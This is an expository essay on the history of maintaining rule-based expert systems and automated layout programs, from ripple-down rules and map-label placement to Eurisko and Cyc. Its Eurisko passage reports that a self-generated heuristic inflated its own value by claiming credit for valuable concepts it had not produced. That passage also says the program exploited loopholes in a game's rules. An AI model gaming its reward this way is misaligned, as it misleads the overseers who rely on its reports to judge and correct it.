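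Wright and colleagues, who built PROSE, did not report how long changes took before and after. Their clearest figure is for order times. For the first product PROSE handled, staff had needed seven to 14 days to get a manually prepared specification to the factory, whereas PROSE could produce a valid order in minutes. This speed is a good reason to use a configurator, but it doesn't show that PROSE was easier to maintain than a rule-based one.

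C-Classic had no general way to express "either this or that" or "not this", because its designers had kept it simple enough to draw conclusions quickly. The developers said this had caused no major problems, though they still needed some rules and calculations alongside the descriptions. Timing was a more persistent difficulty, because AT&T's products changed on a schedule the developers did not control, and PROSE could not produce valid orders for a new feature until someone had described it.

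### Corrections that stay where the expert made them

SALT and PROSE depended on someone finding a good structure for the knowledge in advance. The Australian researchers Compton and Jansen thought it more realistic to begin with almost nothing and correct mistakes as they occurred. Their method, ripple-down rules, grew out of frustration with Garvan ES1, a conventional rule system that added clinical comments to laboratory reports. That system entered use in 1984 and needed continuous maintenance until at least 1989.

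Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, explained how an expert corrects such a system. When the expert disagrees with a conclusion:

1. The program finds the rule that produced it, which is the last rule the case satisfied.
2. It shows how the present case differs from the case that originally led someone to write that rule, called the rule's cornerstone case.
3. The expert gives the right conclusion and chooses one or more of the differences to justify it.
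4. The program adds a new rule as an exception to the one that erred, and stores the present case as the new rule's cornerstone.

In the pure form of the method, nobody ever edits or deletes an old rule.

Suppose the mail room from the earlier example starts again with a single default rule, that every parcel goes in a plain box. A clerk then makes three corrections.

The program puts a 2 kg parcel of glass in a plain box by default. The clerk wants a padded box and gives the glass as the reason, so the program adds Rule 1 as an exception to the default. Next, a 12 kg parcel of glass arrives and Rule 1 assigns it a padded box. The program compares the two parcels and shows the difference in weight. The clerk chooses "over 10 kg" and asks for a wooden crate, which becomes Rule 2, an exception to Rule 1. A 3 kg laptop then gets a plain box by default. The clerk wants a padded box because the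 parcel contains electronics, so the program adds Rule 3, which it will test only when Rule 1 doesn't match.

The rules now form a tree:

- Default: use a plain box.
  - Rule 1: IF the parcel contains glass, THEN use a padded box.
    - Rule 2: IF it weighs more than 10 kg, THEN use a wooden crate.
  - Rule 3: otherwise, IF the parcel contains electronics, THEN use a padded box.

A 12 kg parcel of books meets the condition of Rule 2 but still gets a plain box, because the program tests Rule 2 only if Rule 1 has matched. Every rule therefore has unwritten conditions, like those in Davis and King's ordered lists, but here they are easy to recover. The program can explain Rule 3 by tracing the path to it, which shows that the parcel contains no glass but does contain electronics.

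Ripple-down rules prevent both of the ways an ordinary rule can disturb another. As Menzies noted, they can't add facts for other rules to use, so a change can't spread through working memory. A rule's place in the tree also determines when it applies, so the result doesn't depend on recency or the order of rules in a file.

But useful consequences don't spread either. If a 12 kg computer arrives, Rule 3 puts it in a padded box. To get a crate, the clerk has to add an exception to Rule 3 that repeats the condition and conclusion of Rule 2. In a conventional rule base, a rule that electronics are fragile would have put the computer in a crate automatically, along with any consequences that nobody wanted. With ripple-down rules, the clerk must add the crate exception again for each new type of fragile parcel. If the mail room later raises the weight limit to 15 kg, someone must correct every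 copy.

Richards gave an example of this repetition with a tree that used five rules to identify five animals. If the expert later wanted the program to give each animal's type as well, such as mammal or amphibian, each rule would need an exception, making ten rules in all. A later version of the method, which allowed several conclusions about one case, needed only eight. The repetition seems to have been tolerable in practice. Menzies cited a finding that the trees were about twice as large as the smallest trees that would do the same work.

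The best-known early system was PEIRS, which interpreted pathology reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. According to Menzies, it covered about 20% of human biochemistry and was 95% accurate. He also reported that maintaining a ripple-down system with 2,000 rules took a few minutes a day. By contrast, DEC had five people maintaining R1's rules when it had about 1,000 of them. The comparison is not quite fair, because R1 built each configuration through a long series of dependent steps, whereas a pathology program classifies a set of test results. Richards described later versions of the ripple-down method for configuration and planning, but the PEIRS figures don't show how easy those were to maintain.

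In ripple-down rules, the comparison with cornerstone cases protects only the cases that the program has stored. It therefore cannot guarantee Menzies's claim that the tree correctly classifies every case seen so far. Suppose that, before the second correction, an 11 kg glass table top had gone out in a padded box and the clerk had been satisfied. The program would not have stored that case, because it had required no correction. Rule 2 would now put an identical parcel in a crate, and the program would not warn the clerk of the change.

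The method makes a system easier to maintain but no less brittle. Experts can correct a mistake only after they notice it, and until then the program answers unfamiliar cases without warning that they are unfamiliar. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* proposed a partial remedy, in which the program would detect cases beyond its competence and ask for help. Even a system with few apparent errors would then occasionally warn that somebody should check its output.

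### Builders' reports and controlled comparisons

Most of the evidence for these repairs comes from people who built the systems or worked closely with the builders. Menzies distinguished such reports from experiments, in which researchers run a system or task several times and vary something between runs. He classed the published account of VT as an experience report. His own praise for ripple-down rules should be read with similar caution, since he had published research with Compton and cited no experiment that compared maintaining a ripple-down system with maintaining another kind.

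In a controlled study by Corbridge and colleagues, participants had two hours to extract disorders and other pieces of knowledge from a transcript of a doctor talking to a patient. Some used a model of the problem-solving strategy that researchers had developed over more than a decade, and others used one that the experimenters had invented the night before. The two groups did about equally well, and people with no model did better than both. This counts against the claim that an explicit strategy always makes knowledge easier to collect. But the participants were working from a transcript, not changing an old rule base, and a model that hinders people in a two-hour task might still help over several years.

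Gil and Tallis came closer to testing maintenance. They built a tool that guided people through all the connected edits a change required, so that nobody left a change half finished. Four people made two changes to existing systems, and the changes were easier with the tool. Menzies objected that the design mixed three effects, and with only four participants, differences between individuals could have greatly affected the results.

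The largest gain Menzies reported was in building systems, not changing them. The developers of a toolset that included Burn, a relative of SALT, reported that nine applications took 1 to 17 days to build with the tools and 63 to 250 days without them. Such a large difference is unlikely to be entirely accidental, but Menzies thought it might partly reflect the developers' skill, since they were testing their own tools.

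The builders' reports are still good evidence that people could organise large rule bases in these ways and use them for real work, but much weaker evidence of how much easier the organisation made later changes. To measure that, researchers would have had to give the same changes to people of similar skill, working on the same knowledge with and without the new organisation, and continue until the rule bases were old enough to be hard to change. Menzies cited no trial of this kind. Without one, it is hard to separate the benefit of RIME's problem spaces or PROSE's descriptions from the benefit of starting again with people who had learned from an earlier system's mistakes.

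## Rules for layout, where quality is judged by eye

R1's builders could correct it because DEC's experts could point out errors in its diagrams, such as a module in a backplane that had no room for it. Builders of programs that place names on a map or boxes in a diagram often have no such test. A map may look crowded even when every name is in a permitted place. The builder changes a rule to fix whatever looks wrong, and that part of the map then looks better, but the builder has no measure of whether the program now makes better maps overall.

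A hypothetical map-labelling program puts each town's name to the upper right of its dot. On one map, a harbour town's name runs across a road, so the builder adds a rule: IF a town is on the coast, THEN put its name over the sea. The harbour town now looks right, but on a second map the rule puts a town's name where an island's name used to go, and the island's name ends up on top of a lighthouse. The builder may think the first map improved more than the second got worse, while a colleague may think the opposite. They could look at 50 more maps, but they would have no agreed way to add up the gains and losses.

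### Lettering maps by rules

Lettering a map by hand is slow. Christensen, Marks and Shieber (1995), in *An Empirical Study of Algorithms for Point-Feature Label Placement*, cited a report that cartographers typically place 20 to 30 names an hour, and that lettering can take up to half the time needed for a high-quality map. At that rate, lettering 750 names would take 25 to 38 hours.

Cartographers had Eduard Imhof's written analysis of good lettering, from the 1960s and 1970s, to guide them. Christensen and colleagues called it descriptive rather than prescriptive, and it gave no formula for scoring a map. They thought such a formula would be difficult to write for a whole map, with its towns, rivers and countries, because the quality of lettering can depend on detailed knowledge of the world and on how people see.

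Many builders therefore tried to capture this knowledge in rules. Freeman published work of this kind with Ahn in 1984 and 1987, and with Doerschler in 1992. The rules encoded how to judge a placement, but the program also had to choose positions for all the names at once, because a good position for one name may block the only good position for another.

The rule-based programs made this choice by exhaustive search. In its simplest form, such a program takes the towns in order and puts each name in a position that is still free. When a town has no free position left, the program goes back to the previous town, moves its name to the next free position and tries again. With four possible positions for each name, there are 4^50, or about 10^30, ways to place the names on a map of 50 towns. Going back as soon as a name doesn't fit avoids trying most of them, and programmers found other shortcuts,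 but Christensen and colleagues still found exhaustive methods impractical for maps with as few as 50 points.

Better programming was unlikely to remove this difficulty. Three teams had independently proved results which imply that finding the best lettering is NP-hard. Every known method that guarantees the best arrangement can take impractically long on large maps, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists. A practical program can therefore be expected to find only a good arrangement, which may not be the best.

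Steven Zoraster, who wrote label-placement software for the oil industry, suggested why so many builders had nevertheless used exhaustive search. According to Christensen and colleagues, he thought rules were useful for finding possible positions for a name and for evaluating a finished arrangement. Exhaustive search is also easy to write in a rule system, which can make rules seem suited to every part of the task when they are not. Clancey had found domain knowledge and strategy mixed together in MYCIN's rules. In map lettering, the strategy of exhaustive search was also poor, and better cartographic rules would not have made it practical.

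### Scoring the whole map

The alternative was to write down what makes one map better than another and let a search look for a good one. An objective function is a formula that gives a whole result a score. Christensen and colleagues took theirs from Pinhas Yoeli, who had proposed in 1972 that the quality of town lettering depends on three things:

- how much the names overlap one another or other features of the map;
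- how far the names are from their preferred positions;
- how many towns have no name at all, if the program may leave some out.

A low score means a good map. The formula contains no instructions for placing names, so a programmer can replace the search method without changing the definition of a good map. The formula can also score maps made by a person or a rule-based program. Freeman's group could in principle have kept their rules and used such a score to test each change to them.

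Discrete gradient descent is a simple search method. The program starts with every name in a random position. It then evaluates every possible move of a single name, makes the one that lowers the score most, and repeats this until no move helps. This method can get stuck. In one of the study's examples, four names are obstructed, and moving four others to the left would reduce the number to three. But the first of those moves raises the number to five, so the program never makes that move.

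Simulated annealing gets round this by sometimes accepting a move that makes the map worse. If a move raises the score by ΔE, the program accepts it with probability e^(−ΔE/T), where T is a number called the temperature. Christensen and colleagues set the starting temperature so that the program accepted a third of moves that raised the score by one. They then lowered the temperature by 10% at a time. After ten reductions, the program would accept only about 4% of such moves. It can therefore escape a poor arrangement early in the run, and later it accepts few moves that make the map worse.

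### Six methods on the same maps

Christensen and colleagues tested six methods on randomly generated maps with between 50 and 1,500 towns. They made 25 maps of each size and scored each method by the share of names it placed without overlap. Most methods could choose from four positions for each name, all of which counted as equally good.

Random placement served as a baseline. The greedy method placed names one at a time and never went back to move one. A method by Stephen Hirsch treated overlapping names as objects that push each other apart, and Zoraster's used mathematical programming, with penalties that rose when two names kept colliding. Gradient descent and simulated annealing completed the six. On one sample map of 750 towns, the results were:

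| Method | Names with overlaps | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 564 | 20 |
| Greedy | 341 | 79 |
| Gradient descent | 222 | 210 |
| Hirsch | 222 | 381 |
| Zoraster | 219 | 346 |
| Simulated annealing | 75 | 239 |

Simulated annealing left 90% of the names clear, while the next best method left 71% clear. It also did best across the full range of map sizes and with the real positions of places in Massachusetts. More elaborate versions of gradient descent, which considered two or three moves at once, came closer, but they took about 1,800 and 2,300 lines of code respectively. The three-move version was slower than annealing and less successful.

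People who built search methods also had to patch their programs. Zoraster's basic method tended to get stuck in a loop, with two names leaving a contested spot together and then returning to it together. He stopped this by treating odd-numbered and even-numbered steps differently. Christensen and colleagues considered this change crucial to the method's success, although it had no basis in the mathematics. Zoraster also permanently ruled out some positions in crowded areas. These patches resemble the exceptions that people added to rule bases, but a programmer could test them by running the program on a set of maps and counting the overlaps.

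The study gives strong evidence about search methods but much weaker evidence about map quality. Simulated annealing searched directly for layouts with fewer obstructed names, and the researchers judged it by nearly the same count. They did not ask readers which maps were clearer. They also left Freeman's programs out of the test because exhaustive methods took too long, and used a related but faster greedy method instead. The results therefore don't show how good Freeman's rules were for judging the position of a name.

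The definition of quality also affected which search method was good enough. A version of annealing that never accepted a worse map did nearly as well as full annealing when all four positions were equally good, but it fell to roughly the level of gradient descent when some positions were preferred over others. A builder who adds a new criterion may therefore have to revise the search method as well.

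The 1995 ranking was later overtaken. *An Efficient Algorithm for Scatter Chart Labeling* reported that a 2003 method, which moved labels by simulated forces, had done even better than simulated annealing. It also pointed out a serious drawback of the existing methods. They allowed a label only next to its own point, and this made even some small charts too dense to label well. A search can't find an arrangement that its programmer has excluded, so an incomplete list of permitted positions causes much the same problem as a missing rule. Somebody has to look at the chart, see that a label would be clearer further away, and extend the list.

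Commercial users were nevertheless satisfied enough to continue. *Practical Experience with a Map Label Placement Algorithm* concluded from work on oil and gas maps that mathematical optimisation was an excellent way to place names. The paper came from people who built such software, and they still expected others to finish some maps by hand. They discussed how to display the names the program had left out so that a person could deal with them.

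### Network diagrams by rules and by search

A network diagram shows things as boxes or dots and the connections between them as lines. Programmers can measure features of the drawing such as the number of lines that cross, the total length of the lines and the area of the page. But the *Stony Brook Algorithm Repository*, an online guide to algorithms, notes that goals based on these measurements conflict. Reducing the area, for instance, may force more lines to cross. The guide adds that two radically different drawings of the same network can each be the most appropriate in some context.

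*Automating the layout of network diagrams with specified visual organization* (Kosak, Marks and Shieber, 1994) therefore puts the grouping of nodes ahead of general tidiness. It introduces a notation for specifying a diagram's visual organisation. For example, someone drawing an office network might want six computers in a row with the server centred above them. The program treats these requirements as constraints and uses measures such as line crossings to choose among the drawings that satisfy them.

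Kosak and colleagues then built two programs for this task. The rule-based program, as *Several Issues on the Definition of Algorithm for the* summarised it, selected a layout rule, applied it, and repeated this until every node had a position. The other program was a genetic algorithm, which keeps many complete drawings at once, combines and alters them, and favours the better ones as parents of the next set. It ran on a massively parallel computer, which has many processors working at the same time. They tried both programs on a variety of diagrams.

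The two designs need different repairs when someone dislikes a drawing. In the rule-based program, the fault may lie in a layout rule or in the order in which the program applied the rules. For instance, the rule for centring the server may fail only because an earlier rule has filled the space. It therefore helps to store the rules separately from the order in which the program applies them, as Kowalski had recommended.

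A genetic algorithm has no such order of placement, because it judges complete drawings. The builder can change the criteria for a good drawing without changing the search, but the program has to produce and score a great many drawings. A disappointing result may come from the program's settings, such as how many drawings to keep and how often to alter them, rather than from the criteria.

Dengler, Friedell and Marks (1993), in *Constraint-driven diagram layout*, kept the constraints but used a simpler search. They treated the connections in a diagram as springs and let the nodes settle into place. The method laid out diagrams of 10 to 30 nodes in under 30 seconds on a workstation of the time.

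Some of the same researchers then left more of the judgement to the user. In *An Interactive Constraint-Based System for Drawing Graphs*, Ryall, Marks and Shieber (1997) described GLIDE, an editor for networks of up to about 50 nodes. The user chose from a small set of constraints designed for drawing networks, and could move nodes while the program kept the constraints in force. Ryall and colleagues considered GLIDE superior in many ways to editors built on more general and powerful constraint methods.

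In *Graph Multidrawing*, Biedl, Marks and colleagues (1998) had a program produce many different drawings of the same network for the user to choose from. They wanted users not to have to specify, formally and precisely, everything that makes a drawing nice. People can often pick out a good diagram even when they can't say what makes it good. This works well for one diagram, but the user's choice doesn't by itself improve the next one.

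### Two layouts and one weight

When criteria conflict, an objective function needs weights to state how much each one matters. Suppose a program is choosing between two ways of lettering a small map:

- Layout A has every name in its preferred position, but two of the names overlap.
- Layout B has no overlap, but one name is in an awkward position that carries a penalty of 3.

The score is the overlap weight times the number of overlaps, plus the position weight times the position penalty. The program chooses the layout with the lower score. The position weight is 1 throughout.

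| Overlap weight | Score of layout A | Score of layout B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 | 2 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3 | A |
| 4 | 4 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 4 | 4 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3 | B |

A builder who dislikes the overlap in layout A can raise the overlap weight from 2 to 4, and the program will then choose layout B. The builder has changed a weight rather than a rule, but has still revised the program after seeing a result and disliking it.

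The effect of changing a weight is easier to predict than the effect of adding a rule. If two layouts differ by one overlap, raising the overlap weight from 2 to 4 can reverse the choice between them only if avoiding the overlap adds between 2 and 4 points of position penalty. Raising the weight also can't make the program choose a layout with more overlaps than before, because the increase adds most to the scores of the layouts with the most overlaps. This holds only if the search always finds the layout with the lowest score. The practical methods for large maps don't guarantee that, so an unlucky run may still produce a worse map.

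But the new weight applies to every map. On a crowded one, the program may now push several names into awkward positions to remove overlaps that readers would hardly have noticed. The builder can't use the total score to decide whether the map has improved, because changing the weight also changed the score. Layout A went from 2 to 4 although no name had moved. The separate counts of overlaps and awkward positions remain comparable, but somebody still has to decide how many awkward positions one overlap is worth.

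Deciding how much each criterion should count becomes harder as criteria are added. Rogue Wave's *What is a Good Layout?*, part of the manual for a commercial diagram library, warned that assigning a weight to each criterion is not trivial. It added that optimising for several criteria at once is usually too complex and too slow, so layout programs often rely on heuristics.

The criteria are hard to combine partly because they are measured in different units. There is no natural way to decide how many extra centimetres of line are as bad as one more line crossing, and a large network will have more of both than a small one. To account for size, Mooney, Purchase and Wybrow generated 447,934 drawings and calculated ten common measures of layout quality for them. Researchers can use the resulting distributions to see whether a drawing has unusually many crossings, even when they are comparing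 networks of different sizes. But measurements of the drawings alone can't determine how much crossings should matter compared with, say, symmetry.

### Learning the weights from people's choices

A builder can get evidence about the weights by asking readers to compare layouts. If most readers prefer layout B to layout A, the overlap weight must be more than 3. Suppose that in a second pair, one layout has a single overlap and the other avoids it but has a position penalty of 5. If most readers prefer the layout with the overlap, the weight must be less than 5. Any weight between 3 and 5 fits both judgements, and further comparisons may narrow the range.

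Comparisons can also show that no weight will work. Suppose that in a third pair, readers accept an overlap to avoid a position penalty of only 2. That requires a weight below 2, contradicting the first judgement. Perhaps the overlap in the third pair touched only the tail of one letter, while the one in layout A hid half a name. The formula counts both as one overlap, so the builder has to add a measure of how much the names overlap. Learning can adjust the weights of existing criteria, but a person usually has to notice that one is missing.

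Draco, a system that Dominik Moritz and colleagues presented in 2018, applied this idea to chart design. It stored design guidelines as constraints. Some were absolute, and a chart that broke one was invalid. Others were preferences, each with a weight that set the penalty for breaking it, and a solver looked for the valid chart with the lowest total penalty. Draco could learn these weights from experiments on how well people read different charts, so its developers did not have to set them all by hand.

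When two guidelines conflicted, a maintainer could add results from a new experiment and recalculate the weights instead of writing an exception. The guidelines remained readable statements that a designer could dispute one at a time. But learned weights are only as general as the experiments behind them. If all the experiments used small charts with a few dozen points, the weights offer little guidance on how to trade one guideline against another in a chart with thousands.

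*Scout* (2020), by Swearngin, Wang and colleagues, used a similar division for the screens of mobile phone apps. A designer specified which elements belonged together, what order they should appear in and which to emphasise. Scout turned these requests into constraints on size and position, and a solver produced many layouts that satisfied them. It typically returned 15 layouts, each with nine elements, in under five seconds. A quality score then ranked the layouts so that the designer saw the most promising ones first.

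For each group of elements, this score was the equally weighted sum of three parts, for size, balance and alignment. Swearngin and colleagues described the size part as a penalty for groups whose elements were excessively large or small. But the formula they published is the average of the elements' widths and heights as shares of the screen's, so it always rises as an element grows. A button with 20% of the screen's width and 10% of its height gets 0.15, and one with the full width and half the height gets 0.75. Since a higher total meant a better rank, this part rewarded very large elements. The constraints and the other parts of the score would have limited the effect, but the mismatch shows that a short formula, like a rule, can fail to express what its authors meant.

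In an evaluation, 18 interface designers made more varied layouts with Scout than with a baseline tool, and the quality was similar with both. This is a good result for a program meant to suggest ideas, but it isn't evidence that the program's top-ranked layout was the best.

In *HOLA*, Kieffer, Dwyer and colleagues found that people arranged network diagrams quite differently from a state-of-the-art program. The researchers studied why, and used what they learned to design a layout method whose results looked more like human ones. Studying people's layouts can reveal criteria that nobody had thought to measure and that comparing pairs of a program's own layouts may miss.

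More recent work has made the criteria easier to change and the methods easier to compare. In *STRATISFIMAL LAYOUT*, Di Bartolomeo, Riedewald and colleagues made each criterion for a readable network a separate component of one optimisation problem, so users could combine the components that suited a particular kind of diagram. In January 2026, Di Bartolomeo and colleagues published *GLaDOS*, which presents a collection of benchmark networks, including some they re-created from earlier research. Developers can now test a new method on the same networks as older methods, much as Christensen and colleagues tested six methods on the same maps, but they still have to choose what to measure.

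### Where hand-written rules work better

Rules remain the better choice when speed matters more than the best possible quality. In the 1995 study, the greedy method was much faster than simulated annealing and took a third as much code. A fixed procedure like this may be enough for a program that has to redraw a diagram while someone drags a box across the screen. Speed is a weaker reason to use rules for a finished map, since even in 1995 simulated annealing could label a sample map of towns, roads and rivers in less than a second.

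Predictability is often a better reason for using fixed rules. Simulated annealing starts from a random arrangement and makes random moves, so two runs on the same map can give different results. A programmer can make the runs identical by reusing the random numbers, but adding a single town may still rearrange names on the other side of the map. People who have learned where things are will find this annoying. After interviewing six designers, Swearngin and colleagues added a feature to Scout that tried to repair a layout when the designer's wishes changed, so that the screen would not fill with unfamiliar ones. With fixed rules, a builder can make the same kind of item go in the same place every time.

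Some requirements also shouldn't be traded off against others. If an overlap carries a penalty of 4 points, the program will accept one whenever avoiding it would add more than 4 points elsewhere. That is reasonable for two village names, but not for a name that covers a hazard on a nautical chart. A builder could give such an overlap an enormous penalty, but a rule that forbids it is clearer and can't be outweighed by the sum of smaller penalties. Draco and Scout both kept absolute constraints and used scores only to choose among the permitted results.

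Firm conventions are also easy to write as rules. *Design as Exploring Constraints* (Gross, 1986) describes a study of Victorian house fronts in San Francisco, which found that their builders had followed strict rules in combining the parts. The study used those rules to generate new fronts in the same style. Gross also gives the rule of thumb that a building will stand if its beams span no more than twelve times their depth. An architect who follows it doesn't need to calculate the forces in every beam, and a reviewer can check the beams with a ruler.

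Gross stressed that designers make rules as well as follow them. They adopt and change rules throughout a project, and leave some choices to other people. If the architect specifies only that a wall should be brick, the mason may choose the pattern. Architects seldom state their rules, even after they have drawn an old building often enough to invent variations on it. A programmer who wants to capture a style therefore has to work out many of its rules from the buildings.

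## Disputed explanations: missing knowledge or knowledge that cannot be written down

Architects who can invent variations on an old building without stating its rules might be able to state them if questioned for long enough. Or their skill may not consist of rules at all, in which case any list of rules would be a poor substitute. People disagreed in much the same way about why expert systems were brittle.

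Some thought rule systems failed because their builders had not written down enough knowledge. If they were right, each failure should come from a missing fact that somebody can state, and failures should become rarer as the rule base grows. Others thought that skilled people don't work from rules. In that case, exceptions will keep appearing however many rules people write, and a program built from experts' statements will usually perform worse than the experts. Both explanations fit the experience of adding a rule after each mistake, but they differ over what should happen after a great many additions.

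### McCarthy's cholera patient

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, argued that expert systems were brittle because hardly any of them had the everyday knowledge that ordinary people have. He meant that they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had planned and usually failed to recognise their own limits.

His main example was MYCIN. If a user reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, the program recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera long before the two weeks were over. A doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea too.

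McCarthy thought MYCIN lacked more than a rule about cholera. Someone could have added that rule, but the same gap would have remained for any other disease that kills faster than the drug works. MYCIN could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, antibiotics and sites of infection, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Because it lacked these concepts and made no prognosis, it could not work out what would happen to a patient during the treatment. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, McCarthy added that the cholera case involves two simultaneous processes, the patient losing fluid and the antibiotic killing the bacteria. Nobody had yet found a convenient way to express what people know about simultaneous events.

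He also doubted that production rules could hold this kind of knowledge. Everyone knows that objects often make a noise when they collide. A person can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, explain one, or predict that a dog will bark when an intruder steps on gravel. A production rule stores a fact only as part of one procedure, so each of these uses would need its own rule.

McCarthy preferred statements in mathematical logic, which a program could use for many purposes. Ordinary logic has trouble with exceptions, because adding a fact never cancels an earlier conclusion. In *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of the lecture, he described circumscription, his method for this problem. The program assumes that a property applies to as few things as the known facts allow. Someone can then tell the program that penguins don't fly without editing the statement that birds do.

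McCarthy did not claim that every program needs common sense. Chess programs managed without it, and the doctors using MYCIN were supposed to supply their own. His argument therefore covers only programs that have to deal with the wider world without such help. This narrower scope makes it more plausible, since the systems that worked don't contradict it.

### Eurisko and the trillion-credit fleet

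Lenat came to a similar view by building programs that contained too little knowledge. In an interview reported in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), he described an early one, Beings, which simulated about a hundred experts who cooperated to write software. It reproduced a well-known program that learned to recognise arches, but it couldn't do anything else. Lenat said that a psychologist might know 500,000 things, and he had given the simulated psychologist only the ten it needed for that task.

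Lenat's next program, AM, got further, but its share of good new concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10% as it moved away from the set theory its heuristics were written for. Lenat's *The Nature of Heuristics* describes heuristics as "compiled hindsight", and AM had no way to create new ones. He therefore designed Eurisko, first conceived in 1976, to test, change and combine its own heuristics.

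The program's best-known results came from Traveller, a war game in which players designed fleets of futuristic ships within a budget of a trillion credits. A fleet could have up to 100 ships, with about 50 choices for each, and the rules filled more than a hundred pages. Lenat described the program's method in *EURISKO* (1983). He first entered 146 concepts from the game by hand. Eurisko then designed fleets and simulated battles between them. It turned differences between the winner and the loser into possible design rules, which it tested against earlier battles or in new ones. For example, it started with a value of 500 for energy guns and lowered this to 100 after many simulations in which heavily armoured ships were immune to them.

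Most players entered about 20 large ships with one huge gun each. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. This fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a different fleet.

Eurisko typically ran overnight, and each morning Lenat went through the results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. His impression, which was not based on measurement, was that credit for the win should be split "about 60/40%" between himself and the program, and he said neither could have won alone. By his account, Eurisko produced all the innovative designs and identified most of them as valuable, while he spotted the rest and removed errors that would have wasted a great deal of time.

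The program did need supervision. Johnson reported that one new heuristic did nothing useful but kept rising in value because it found the most valuable new concepts and entered its own name as their creator.

Lenat also admitted that Eurisko had found loopholes in the game rather than principles of naval design. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, such as from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat thought the program's lack of common sense had helped here, because it had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like. This fits McCarthy's view that some tasks don't require common sense, since the written rules of Traveller covered everything that could happen in the game. In elementary mathematics, which people had explored for much longer,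 Eurisko found no powerful new heuristics.

### Cyc's hand-written common sense

In 1984 Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. According to the summary of Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Lenat expected that people would need to enter millions of facts and rules before Cyc knew enough to learn by reading and by running its own scientific experiments.

The entries were things that people rarely say. Lenat (1995) gave as examples that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, while half a table isn't a table. He pointed out that such facts rarely appear even in children's encyclopedias, because their writers assume readers already know them.

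To find missing knowledge, Cyc's staff looked for places where a writer had relied on what readers already knew. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers know that the head belongs to the horse because horses have heads and barns don't. A staff member would record this, then try to generalise it. "Horses have heads" might become "animals have heads", which holds by default despite a few exceptions. Software helped staff generalise and pointed out existing entries that seemed to contradict the new one. The staff could often resolve a contradiction by limiting each statement to the context in which it was true, such as a period of years.

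A generalisation saved Cyc's staff from writing up to 100 million separate statements. Those statements would have recorded that a moose is not a mouse, and likewise for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. The staff instead gave Cyc the biological classification and a single rule that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other.

Lenat and Marcus counted tens of millions of hand-written assertions in Cyc and 2,000 person-years of work over four decades. Liu's *Cyc* gives the totals as 30 million rules and $200 million. In WIRED's *CYC-O*, the interviewer reminded Lenat that he had at first thought a million rules would be enough. As with R1, the number of rules is a poor measure of knowledge. Two thousand person-years is about four million working hours, which allows only eight minutes for each of 30 million rules, even if the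 staff had done nothing else. The software must have done much of the work, or many of the entries must have been simple.

Cyc's builders also had to work out how the system should use the facts they had written down. A general program for logical deduction could in principle have drawn any conclusion that followed from Cyc's assertions, but it was far too slow. The staff turned it off after noticing that it had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row. Cyc relied instead on more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs, each fast on one kind of problem. When Cyc was too slow in a new application, the staff showed its chain of reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided such a laborious route. For balancing chemical equations, the experts used a special notation and a procedure based on it. Cyc's builders kept this control knowledge separate from the statements of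 fact, as Kowalski had recommended, but they still had to collect it task by task.

Cyc found paying users. The project became an independent company in 1994 and won its first substantial government contract in 1996, according to MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp*. By 2002 the American military had invested $25 million and was testing Cyc for intelligence work against terrorism, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). Lycos had used it to improve web searches, and other companies used it to combine databases. In a later project with the Cleveland Clinic, doctors could type requests in English to find patients who might suit a clinical study. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) noted that this required adding information to the knowledge base and building a new interface. Cyc's general knowledge may have made the project easier, but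 specialised work was still necessary.

Most judgements of Cyc as a route to general intelligence since Lenat's death in 2023 have been unfavourable. Liu called it a failure and found no evidence that it had general intelligence, though he complained that the company's secrecy made it hard to assess. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called it "a magnificent experiment" that he had never managed to use. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat 1950–2023*, thought machines still had to learn to represent and reason about common sense, but did not expect anyone to use Cyc as it stood in place of a language model.

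The missing-knowledge explanation is hard to refute by counting rules, because a supporter can always say that 30 million were still too few. But Lenat had also made a more specific prediction, that Cyc would eventually have enough knowledge to learn on its own, and after 40 years this had not happened. The project is therefore good evidence that people can write down a great deal of common sense, but it gives little support to the idea that doing so leads to a program that no longer needs people to teach it.

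### Five stages of skill

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician there, thought Lenat and McCarthy were looking for the wrong thing. In *Mind over Machine* (1986) they accepted that people often begin with rules, but argued that they leave them behind as they improve. They described five stages:

1. A novice follows rules about features that anyone can recognise. A learner driver, for instance, changes gear at a particular speed.
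2. An advanced beginner also uses features that are hard to define but familiar from experience, such as the sound of the engine.
3. A competent performer chooses a goal or plan, and uses it to decide which features matter.
4. A proficient performer sees at once what matters in a situation, but still has to work out what to do about it.
5. An expert sees what to do as well.

The Dreyfuses thought that experts recognise a situation as similar to ones they have met before, without listing the features it shares with them. They tested this by having Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own, which suggests that his play didn't depend on conscious calculation. But the result doesn't rule out that his brain was following rules he was unaware of, and the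 test involved only one player.

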